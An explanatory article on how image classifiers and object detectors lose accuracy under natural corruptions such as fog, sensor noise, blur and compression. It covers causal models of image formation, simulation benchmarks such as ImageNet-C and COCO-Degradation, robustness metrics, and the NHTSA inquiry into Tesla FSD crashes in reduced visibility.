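# Robustness of computer vision networks to natural image corruptions, and its causal interpretation

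## Natural corruptions and the causal vocabulary needed to describe them

Neural networks that recognise objects in photographs make more mistakes when the photographs are poor. A network that correctly labels a stop sign photographed on a clear morning may mislabel it when photographed from the same spot in fog, though a person will usually recognise the sign in both pictures. Fog is a natural corruption, meaning a degradation of an image that comes from the environment, the camera or later processing, and that nobody chose in order to fool a model. Motion blur, sensor noise, glare and heavy file compression are others. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) report in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that accuracy is often as much as 30 to 40% lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones. They also propose describing corruptions by what causes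 them, which requires some vocabulary from statistics and causal inference.

### Classifiers and accuracy

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, stored as an array of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "bicycle". In a deep neural network, this function is a chain of simpler functions, called layers, with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs labelled images through the network and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the errors on those images.

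A network can do well on its training images without doing well on new ones, so developers hold some labelled images back as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the predicted label matches the true one. With n test images, true labels yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ,

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Test accuracy is an average over conditions, weighted by how often each occurs in the test set. Suppose two classifiers both label 95% of clear images correctly, but in fog one labels 90% correctly and the other 55%. If one test image in a hundred is foggy, their overall accuracies are 94.95% and 94.6%, a difference that is easy to overlook. If the test set has no foggy images, both score 95%. A high test score is therefore good evidence about conditions that are common in the test set, weak evidence about rare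 ones, and no direct evidence about those it lacks.

### Corruptions and attacks

Much of the research on the reliability of these networks concerns adversarial perturbations rather than natural corruptions. To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker looks for a small change δ to the image x that makes the network's error on x + δ as large as possible, usually under a limit on the size of δ (for instance, no pixel value may change by more than a small amount). Early experiments found that changes too slight for a person to notice could turn a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one.

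Unlike an adversarial perturbation, fog isn't designed to fool the network, and it would look the same if the network had different parameters or didn't exist. Fog can also be a large change, visibly altering nearly every pixel. The two problems therefore need different measurements. Robustness to an attacker depends on the network's worst result within the permitted limit, while robustness to weather depends on how the network performs across the conditions that occur and how often each occurs.

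Researchers have used "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial perturbations, resistance to natural corruptions, and several other things, including plain test accuracy and performance on data from a new domain. Drenkow and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to July 2021 and found clear formal definitions only for adversarial robustness. Natural corruptions had received far less attention, although they reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

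A US investigation suggests that degraded camera images may endanger road users. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into four crashes of Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. By 18 March 2026, when the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes it had reviewed failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. In its notice opening the new stage, NHTSA estimated that 3.2 million vehicles were concerned and listed six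 more incidents to analyse. In July, it sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), about performance in conditions "such as glare, fog, and airborne dust". On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. No news of a recall or of the inquiry's closing had appeared by early December 2026. The alleged defect is the software's failure to detect that visibility has degraded and to warn the driver in time, which is narrower than poor recognition in fog. The crashes do not measure how much fog reduces accuracy, and the agency has not yet reached a final finding.

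### The population and the sample

In one of its July requests, NHTSA asked how large the training and test datasets were for two of Tesla's "failsafe" updates, and how many of the examples in them represented fog, glare or airborne dust. The request addresses the central statistical problem, which is that fog can be common on the roads but nearly absent from the dataset.

The population distribution is the distribution over all the images that the data-generating process can produce. That process consists of everything that determines which images and labels arise, including scenes, weather, cameras, processing and labelling. The training sample is the finite set of images on which a developer trained the model. If one in 100,000 images from a roadside camera in Florida shows snow, snow belongs to the population distribution, but a sample of 10,000 independently drawn images has about a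 90% chance of containing none ((1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.90). A test set of the same size, drawn in the same way, will probably contain none either, so the test won't reveal that the training sample lacked snow.

Collecting more data makes a sample more likely to include rare conditions, but the network may still learn little from them. NHTSA asked Tesla to account for public statements, including a post arguing that FSD can react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare" because the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Miles driven are not training examples unless someone selects and labels them. With a million images from the Florida camera, the chance of having no snow falls to about 1 in 22,000, but the expected number of snowy images is only ten. Ten images in a million have almost no effect on the average that training tries to improve.

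Researchers disagree about whether corruptions involve a change in distribution. Drenkow and colleagues treat them as rare draws from an unchanged population distribution. Gojić and colleagues (2023), in *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision*, describe natural robustness as maintaining performance under distribution shifts, which in the causal account are changes to the data-generating process. Snow in Florida, for example, could be a rare event in the usual climate, or it could be treated as a change in the process, as if the camera had moved to another climate. Which description fits depends on the process assumed at the start, which a causal model makes explicit.

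### A dark scene as a causal model

A camera on automatic settings receives little light when it photographs a street at dusk. To produce an image of normal brightness, it can keep the shutter open longer, raise the sensor gain (the ISO setting, which amplifies the signal), or do some of each. A longer exposure blurs whatever moves. A car crossing the frame at 600 pixels per second travels one pixel during an exposure of 1/600 of a second, and 20 pixels during one of 1/30. Raising the gain instead avoids this blur but leaves the image grainy, because the sensor has caught few photons and the gain amplifies noise along with the signal.

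Drenkow, Paul and colleagues use this example in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, along with a third control, the aperture, which can stay fixed here. They note that correcting one setting may only trade one distortion for another, for example by reducing motion blur but increasing noise. Adding blur to a finished image while holding everything else fixed does not reproduce this trade-off.

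A causal graph shows the dependence by drawing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from the light in the scene to the exposure time and the gain. Another runs from exposure time to gain, because the camera uses gain to make up the brightness that the exposure did not supply. All three variables also have arrows to the image. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, since no variable causes itself.

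A structural causal model, or SCM, adds one equation for each variable. With L for light, E for exposure time, G for gain and X for the image:

- L = f_L(U_L)
- E = f_E(L, U_E)
- G = f_G(L, E, U_G)
- X = f_X(L, E, G, U_X)

These are the structural equations. Each gives a variable's value from its direct causes and a random term U, which stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as the clouds in U_L, the make of the camera in U_E, and the objects in view and their speed in U_X. Drawing values for the random terms and solving the equations in order produces one photograph together with its settings. The model's population distribution is the distribution of photographs this procedure generates, and a training sample is the result of running it a finite number of times.

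The model so far describes how photographs are normally produced, and an intervention changes that process. The intervention do(E = 1/30 s) replaces the second equation with a fixed exposure of 1/30 of a second for every picture, regardless of the light, which removes the arrow from light to exposure. Light keeps its usual distribution, because changing a camera setting does not affect the light in the scene, while gain and image respond to the new exposure through their original equations. Conditioning is a different operation that selects the photographs that happen to have an exposure of 1/30 of a second, and it can give a very different result.

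Made-up figures for 1,000 photographs show by how much:

| Light | Exposure | Photographs | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Short | 760 | 95% |
| Bright | Long | 40 | 90% |
| Dark | Short | 40 | 70% |
| Dark | Long | 160 | 65% |

The classifier is right on 70% of the long-exposure pictures and about 94% of the short-exposure ones. Yet in either kind of light, a long exposure lowers accuracy by only 5 points. Most of the 24-point gap is due to confounding, meaning that darkness makes long exposures more likely and also makes pictures harder to classify for other reasons.

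Suppose we set the exposure instead of observing it, leaving the 800 bright scenes and 200 dark ones unchanged. If light is the only confounder, accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85% when every exposure is long and 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% when every exposure is short, so the effect of exposure is 5 points. If an engineer mistook the 24-point difference for the effect of exposure and redesigned the camera to use only short exposures, accuracy over all 1,000 photographs would rise only from 89% to 90%.

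The result depends on which arrows the graph contains. If the camera had a fixed exposure schedule that did not depend on the light, there would be no arrow from light to exposure, and in this example observing the exposure and setting it would give the same result. The photographs alone may not be enough to determine which graph is right, so choosing one requires knowledge of how cameras work. Drenkow and colleagues therefore treat a graph as an explicit hypothesis about the imaging process that specialists can correct.

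A soft intervention changes how often something happens by replacing a variable's distribution with a chosen one, while leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose that 80% of the scenes are dark instead of 20%. The camera is still as likely as before to lengthen its exposure in a dark scene, and the classifier is the same, but its overall accuracy drops from 89% to about 72%. Drenkow and colleagues consider it natural to test robustness this way, by making rare conditions common in the test and reporting that result separately from the ordinary one. For example, a tester can add heavy snow to every test image of a Florida street sign, even though snow is rare there.

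## Where corruptions arise between the scene and the stored image

The blur and noise in the dusk photograph both arose at the sensor. Other corruptions arise earlier, in the air between the object and the lens, or later, when software processes and compresses the image. Physics determines how strong a corruption is at each stage, and the usual simulations reproduce only part of that physics.

Corruptions can be compared by their pixel statistics and their spatial frequencies. Pixel statistics include the average of the pixel values, their spread, and how similar neighbouring pixels are. Spatial frequencies describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*,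 subtracted clean images from their corrupted versions and computed the average strength of each frequency in the difference. Because photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, the paper calls a corruption "high-frequency" if its share of high frequencies is large compared with that of photographs.

Most robustness tests use simulated corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known set in ImageNet-C, a benchmark of finished photographs to which a program has added one of 15 corruptions at one of five severity levels.

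### Fog, snow, rain and darkness

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight. The standard optical model combines the two effects at each pixel:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with distance because each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. With β = 0.02 per metre, the camera receives 82% of the light from an object 10 metres away, 37% from 50 metres and 5% from 150 metres.

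Two surfaces at the same distance, with clear-air values J₁ and J₂, differ by (J₁ − J₂)t in fog. If the letters on a sign differ from their background by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference at 150 metres is 0.02, or about five of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Fog therefore moves pixel values towards A and narrows their spread. Rearranging the equation gives I − J = (1 − t)(A − J), so at any one distance the change is a negative of the image scaled by 1 − t, plus a constant. That change emphasises low frequencies as much as the image does, which fits the spectra that Yin and colleagues measured for fog and for reduced contrast.

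The spectrum does not fully describe fog, however. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency, and trained a classifier on images containing it. On the heaviest fog, this classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 74% for one with ordinary training. This is probably because the noise is independent of the underlying image, while the change fog makes at every pixel depends on it.

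ImageNet-C generates fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which repeatedly subdivides a grid and adds smaller and smaller random offsets to produce a cloud-like pattern. Each photograph gets its own pattern, but the fog's thickness doesn't depend on distance, so a pedestrian five metres away can disappear while the hills on the horizon stay visible.

Rain and snow consist of larger particles, which the camera can record individually. A raindrop falling at 9 metres per second leaves a 15-centimetre streak in a 1/60-second exposure. A snowflake falling at 1 metre per second moves less than 2 centimetres in that time and looks like a blob. Nearby particles hide parts of the scene and add very bright pixels, as well as high frequencies at their outlines. Distant particles merge into a veil that lowers contrast much as fog does. Simulations commonly add smeared bright specks to the photograph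 but omit the veil's dependence on distance. ImageNet-C includes snow and frost, which imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, but not rain. The corruption closest to rain is spatter, one of four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for validation.

Darkness scales down the light from every surface by the same factor. This lowers both the average and the spread of the pixel values but leaves the relative strengths of the spatial frequencies unchanged. Darkening a daylight photograph in software reproduces these changes but not the noise that appears when few photons reach the sensor.

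### Photons, lenses and movement

Photons reach a pixel at random moments, so two exposures of the same scene give slightly different counts. If the expected count is λ, the probability of counting exactly k photons follows the Poisson distribution:

P(N = k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

The mean and variance of this distribution are both λ, so its standard deviation is √λ and the signal-to-noise ratio is λ/√λ = √λ. A pixel that receives 100 photons on average has a ratio of 10, and one that receives 4 has a ratio of 2. Raising the gain does not change the ratio.

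The sensor's electronics add read noise, whose size σ does not depend on the light. If each photon frees one electron, the signal-to-noise ratio becomes λ/√(λ + σ²). With a read noise of 3 electrons, it falls from 10 to 9.6 in the brighter pixel and from 2 to 1.1 in the darker one. Read noise therefore matters mainly in shadows and at night.

Noise increases the spread of pixel values but leaves their average unchanged, except where values are clipped at black or white. If the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, the noise has equal power at all spatial frequencies. A photograph has little power at the high frequencies that carry fine detail, so noise obscures that detail first.

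ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise, with the same spread in bright and dark areas; shot noise, which follows the Poisson distribution; and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, as bit errors can. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to real sensor noise by combining photon noise with electronic noise. Its low-light corruption darkens the image, then adds both. Both sets of corruptions are applied to a finished photograph. In a camera, software fills in missing colours and smooths the image after the sensor records the noise, which makes errors in neighbouring pixels more alike and changes the noise's spectrum.

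A lens in focus sends the light from each point in the scene to roughly one pixel. Defocus spreads that light over a small disc, and movement during the exposure spreads it along a line. If k(q) is the share of the light that lands q pixels away, the blurred image B is

B(p) = Σ_q k(q) J(p − q).

This operation is a convolution, and k is its kernel. The shares add up to 1, so the average brightness stays the same, but neighbouring pixels become more alike and the spread shrinks. In the frequency description, a convolution multiplies each wave pattern by its own factor. The car in the earlier example moved 20 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure, which gives a line-shaped kernel 20 pixels long. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels along the direction of travel vanish, because each pixel averages one full cycle of light and dark. Stripes that repeat every 40 pixels keep 64% of their contrast,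 and stripes that repeat every 200 pixels keep 98%. Stripes parallel to the movement are unaffected.

ImageNet-C applies one blur kernel to the whole picture. In a real photograph, focus depends on distance, and when the camera moves sideways, near objects smear further than distant ones. The lens also blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the blurred parts of a real photograph can still have sharp grain. ImageNet-C blurs the finished photograph, which smooths the grain along with the scene.

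The point-spread function, the pattern a particular lens produces from a single point of light, is a better starting point for testing lens faults. *CIDPL* (2026) describes a software library that applies these patterns to images on a graphics processor while an object detector is running, so researchers do not have to prepare a blurred dataset beforehand.

### Compression and other processing

After the sensor has recorded the scene, software reconstructs the colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges, adjusts the white balance and usually compresses the result. JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and writes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength F of each pattern by a step size q and rounds the result, so that a viewer later recovers

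F′ = q · round(F/q).

Rounding to a step of 10 turns a strength of 23 into 20 and a strength of 4 into 0. The steps are usually larger for high frequencies, so compression removes fine detail first and changes the average brightness little. Because the encoder handles each block separately, heavy compression also leaves false edges every eight pixels.

Pixelation gives every pixel in a block the same value, as happens when software enlarges a low-resolution image. Detail smaller than a block disappears, the spread of values shrinks if the new value is the block's average, and the block boundaries add high frequencies. Quantisation reduces the number of distinct values a pixel can take. Going from 8 bits to 3 leaves 8 values instead of 256, so each step is 32 times as wide. A smooth sky breaks into bands with visible edges, and faint texture may vanish. The letters on the foggy sign differ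 from their background by only five of the original 8-bit steps, so they would vanish too unless a boundary between the new values fell within that gap.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even their test of Gaussian noise includes some compression. Kar and colleagues also simulate video compression. They create a short video from a single photograph by moving a virtual camera, compress the video, and keep one frame.

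An image can also be corrupted when a processing step fails. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports tests in which researchers switched off individual processing steps and ran driving detectors on the resulting images. Without demosaicing, the step that reconstructs full colour from a sensor whose pixels each record one colour, some detectors could not process the images at all. Missing sharpening did less harm. Even at the strongest setting the study describes, four detectors kept an average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, of at least 70%. No detector was significantly more robust than the others across the failures.

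### Simulating corruptions with depth

Much of what the flat simulations leave out depends on distance. Kar and colleagues therefore built 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20 corruptions, most of which require a photograph and a depth map giving the distance at each pixel. Their fog follows the equation above. For defocus, they cut the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer according to its distance from the plane of focus, and recombine the layers. For camera motion, they turn the photograph into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it, fill the gaps that appear behind objects, and combine the views.

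ImageNet photographs come without depth maps, so Kar and colleagues estimate depth with MiDaS, a neural network that predicts it from a single picture. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists only 12 of the corruptions for the ImageNet version. This version omits changes of viewpoint and objects hidden behind other objects, because the program needs a full 3D model of the scene to produce them.

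To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their defocus with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, on 200 images. The errors of a network that estimates surface orientation had a correlation of 0.80 between the two versions, and the uniform defocus of ImageNet-C matched After Effects less well. In a second check, on 1,280 images, they created corruptions from both true depth and the MiDaS depth estimates, and the errors had a correlation of 0.79.

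These checks support the method as a simpler substitute for elaborate simulation. They are weaker evidence about real photographs, because After Effects is also a simulation. Kar and colleagues used it because labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce. A high correlation means only that images that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other, and the network could still make much larger errors on one version.

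Training experiments suggest that the difference between flat and depth-based corruptions affects robustness. Training on flat corruptions lowered the surface-orientation error on the After Effects images from 7.84 to 6.50, and adding depth-based corruptions lowered it to 4.94. On OASIS, a set of ordinary photographs, the same addition raised the error slightly, from 23.67 to 24.65 degrees, so the benefit was specific to corrupted images. *Omnidata* (2021) reports that networks trained only on depth-based refocusing withstood both refocusing and flat blur better than networks trained on flat blur.

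The choice of simulation matters less for comparing classifiers, but it can still affect the result. Kar and colleagues found similar general trends on the flat and depth-based versions of ImageNet. But ANT, a training method that uses noise, did better on the flat version than AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image. The two performed about equally on the depth-based version.

Fog added to a clear-day image keeps that image's exposure and noise, even when the fog is rendered using depth. Real fog changes how much light reaches the lens, and an automatic camera may then set a different exposure and gain. Drenkow and colleagues point out that weather and time of day also alter how each camera setting affects image quality.

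### The Fraunhofer taxonomy

Researchers have simulated many similar-looking corruptions and need a way to record which is which. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) labels each one by the stage at which it mainly arises and by its main visible effect. The stages are the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing software, and the transfer of data through the system. The eleven categories of visible effect are noise, blur, weather, compression, colour, illumination, geometry, resolution, occlusion, texture and contrast, and changes over time in video.

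From these labels they form twelve groups:

| Group | Usual cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G1 Noise | Sensor and optics | Photon noise, defective pixels |
| G2 Blur | Sensor and optics | Defocus, motion blur |
| G3 Resolution | Processing | Pixelation, rescaling |
| G4 Compression | Processing | JPEG artefacts, quantisation |
| G5 Colour | Processing | Wrong white balance |
| G6 Brightness and exposure | Processing | Wrong gamma or black level |
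| G7 Geometry | Processing | Stretching, rotation |
| G8 Weather | Environment | Fog, snow, frost |
| G9 Occlusion | Environment | Dirt or droplets on the lens |
| G10 Sharpness and contrast | Processing | Oversharpening, tone mapping |
| G11 System and transfer | Data transfer | Memory or cable faults |
| G12 Video | Varies | Flicker, dropped frames |

Grouping corruptions by cause separates some that look alike, but assigning a cause is partly a matter of judgement. Becker and colleagues assign the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C to processing, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to lighting and the object's colour. The same program lowers the contrast under either explanation, so its output cannot show which is right. Becker and colleagues accept that their scheme simplifies corruptions with mixed causes, and they do not present it as the only correct classification.

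They put the taxonomy to use in COCO-Degradation, a test for object detectors based on the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. It brings together 59 corruption programs, or operators, from three traditions:

- 19 follow ImageNet-C, including its four validation corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) had already carried this set over to detection.
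- 24 come from research on image quality, which studies how people perceive distortions.
- 16 imitate failures of real cameras, such as a damaged focus motor, a faulty white balance or a broken connection.

Applying every operator at five levels to every image gives 1,475,000 corrupted images. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which is average precision averaged over the object classes and over increasingly strict thresholds for how closely a predicted box matches the true one.

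The main tests used YOLOv10-m, a fast general-purpose detector. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C operators generally lowered its mAP more than the image-quality operators did. The camera failures often caused abrupt losses unlike those from either of the other sets. A companion study, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR, which has a different type of architecture, on a mixture of ImageNet-C corruptions. The mAP of all four also fell steadily as severity rose. Part of the loss under elastic transformation is an artefact, because the program distorts the image without moving the true boxes to match.

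### What "severity 3" means

A severity level is a number that selects settings in a program, such as the width of a blur kernel or the quality of a JPEG. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes an image by using three measures to compare corrupted images with their clean originals.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixel values of two images. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE), in decibels. A root-mean-square error of 10% of the full range gives 20 dB, and larger errors give lower values.

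The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows x and y at the same place in the two images:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is a window's average, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, which rises as images become less alike.

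LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained neural network and measures the weighted distance between the network's internal responses. Its designers fitted the weights to human judgements of similarity. Higher values again mean a stronger corruption.

At level 3, the operators differ widely:

| Operator at level 3 | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
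| JPEG, ImageNet-C set | 26.7 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C set | 22.9 | 0.015 | 0.402 |
| Gaussian blur, image-quality set | 27.4 | 0.081 | 0.161 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C set | 12.3 | 0.193 | 0.311 |
| Fog, camera-failure set | 10.1 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| Quantisation, image-quality set | 50.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Two of these operators are both called Gaussian blur but differ greatly in strength. By PSNR and LPIPS, level 3 in the image-quality set is about as strong as level 1 in the ImageNet-C set (27.5 dB and 0.171). The quantisation operator made no measurable difference at any level. A higher level can also be weaker than a lower one, as in the ImageNet-C set, where changing the colour saturation gives an LPIPS of 0.187 at level 2 but only 0.083 at level 3.

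ImageNet-C was designed as a stress test, while image-quality researchers choose levels that people can tell apart. Becker and colleagues cite this difference to explain why the ImageNet-C operators harm detectors more at the same level. For Gaussian blur, the measurements suggest a simpler explanation: the ImageNet-C version blurs the image more. Unequal strength could also affect other comparisons, such as the one in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) of COCO detectors on flat and depth-based corruptions at severity 3. If a detector does better under one corruption than another, the first may simply have been applied more weakly.

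The values in the SSIM column may not be comparable between the sets. At level 5, the two Gaussian blurs have similar PSNR (20.8 and 21.3 dB) and LPIPS (0.544 and 0.491), but 1 − SSIM is 0.032 for the ImageNet-C version and 0.393 for the other. This twelvefold difference suggests that the SSIM settings differed between the sets, so PSNR and LPIPS are safer for comparing them. Kar and colleagues had earlier used SSIM to correct unequal levels by adjusting each depth-based corruption until its average SSIM at each level matched that of its flat counterpart.

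None of the three measures predicts how much accuracy a network will lose, and Becker and colleagues do not use them that way. The measures also require a clean original, which a photograph taken in real fog does not have.

The taxonomy is causal only in that it identifies the stage of the imaging pipeline where each corruption mainly arises. It has no structural equations and does not predict the result of an intervention. For example, it puts the grain and the motion blur in the dusk photograph in separate groups and attributes both groups to the sensor and optics. The structural causal model of that photograph instead traces both corruptions to the darkness of the scene.

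## Measuring the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy

The robustness gap is a model's accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on corrupted ones. Each type of corruption at each strength gives a separate gap, so a benchmark has to combine dozens of them into a score. Reasonable ways of combining them can lead to different conclusions about which of two models is more robust.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

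ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 object classes, and researchers usually report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to all of them at each severity, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
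- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corrupted image has a clean version with the same label, so a difference in accuracy between the two sets comes from the corruption rather than from harder photographs. Developers may train on any data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. A network trained on the test corruptions could score well just by learning the effects of those 15 corruptions.

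The score starts from the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the error of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

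A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

Suppose a benchmark has only two corruptions, fog and noise. Averaged over the severities, a model has an error of 40% in fog and 60% under noise, while the reference model has 80% and 90%. The corruption errors are 40/80 = 0.5 and 60/90 = 0.667, so the mCE is 58.3. If the clean errors are 20% for the model and 43% for the reference, the relative errors are 20/37 = 0.541 and 40/47 = 0.851, so the relative mCE is 69.6. Averaged over the two corruptions, the model's error is about 58% of the reference's, but its increase in error over clean images is about 70% of the reference's.

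Drenkow and colleagues print both formulas differently in their 2021 review. They divide at each severity separately and add up the ratios without averaging, so AlexNet would score 75 on ImageNet-C instead of 1. Dividing their total by 75 would not always match the original formula, which gives more weight to the severities at which AlexNet makes more errors. For example, if a model has errors of 10% and 60% at two severities where AlexNet has 50% and 90%, the original formula gives 70/140 = 0.50, while averaging the two ratios gives 0.43.

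### The effect of clean accuracy

A model's mCE can fall without any change in its robustness gap. If a model has 30% error on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, and an improved version has 20% and 50%, both lose 30 points of accuracy on corrupted images. If the reference model has 80% error on corrupted images, the mCE drops from 75 to 62.5, but the relative mCE stays the same.

Drenkow and colleagues also describe the robustness score, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. In this example, it rises from 40/70 = 0.57 to 50/80 = 0.63, so it too improves with clean accuracy alone.

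The same thing happened with real networks. ResNet-50, a deeper network that became a standard point of comparison, beats AlexNet by a wide margin on two of these measures and loses narrowly on two others. The accuracies on ImageNet-C below follow from the errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for each corruption:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
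| Average accuracy on ImageNet-C | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Robustness gap | 35.4 points | 37.1 points |
| Robustness score | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet, and that corruption robustness itself had barely changed. Some larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101's clean error was only 2.9 points below ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 62.2 and its relative mCE was 80.1.

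Both kinds of measure are needed. A model that predicts "bicycle" for every image has a gap of zero and a perfect robustness score of 1. Someone choosing a network for a foggy road mainly needs to know its accuracy in fog. The gap is more useful to a researcher testing whether a new training method has made a network less sensitive to fog or only better at recognising objects in general.

Effective robustness is an attempt to separate those two effects. Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They tested many existing models on an ordinary test set and on a shifted one, and fitted a curve β that predicts the second accuracy from the first. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

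ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

If the curve predicts 55% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 76% ordinary accuracy, and the model reaches 60%, its effective robustness is 5 points. If a second model has 80% ordinary accuracy and also reaches 60% on the shifted images, but the curve predicts 60% for it, its effective robustness is zero. Drenkow and colleagues call β a log-linear fit but print it as a number that multiplies acc₁, which would make the prediction a straight line through zero.

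Relative robustness, a companion measure, is the gain in accuracy on the shifted data when a developer changes model f into f′: τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f). A method that only improves general recognition can have a positive τ while its effective robustness, ρ, stays at zero. A weakness of effective robustness is that it depends on which models were used to fit the curve. A model that looks exceptional compared with the networks of 2020 may be ordinary compared with later ones.

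### AlexNet's weaknesses and equal weights

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more influence than others. AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so removing one point of error on brightness lowers a model's mCE 1.6 times as much as removing one point on impulse noise. The imbalance is greater in the relative mCE. AlexNet loses 13.0 points of accuracy to brightness and 48.8 to impulse noise, so a point on brightness counts 3.8 times as much.

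A single corruption can noticeably change a network's average. SqueezeNet is a small network with roughly the same clean accuracy as AlexNet. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 17.2 points and SqueezeNet's by more than twice that, which gives SqueezeNet a relative error of 229 on this corruption. Its relative mCE is 117.9, but would be about 110 without JPEG.

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even an imaginary one with 100% error on every corruption, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates. That average is easier to interpret and does not depend on the quirks of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The main argument for keeping AlexNet as the baseline is that years of published results use it.

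After the division, each corruption counts for one fifteenth of the score. The same paper, however, defines corruption robustness as a model's expected accuracy over corruptions drawn at approximately their real-world frequencies. Drenkow and colleagues criticise the equal weights because natural conditions differ widely in how often they occur and how much harm they do. They suggest estimating the frequencies from image metadata, or from a known causal graph when the images are simulated.

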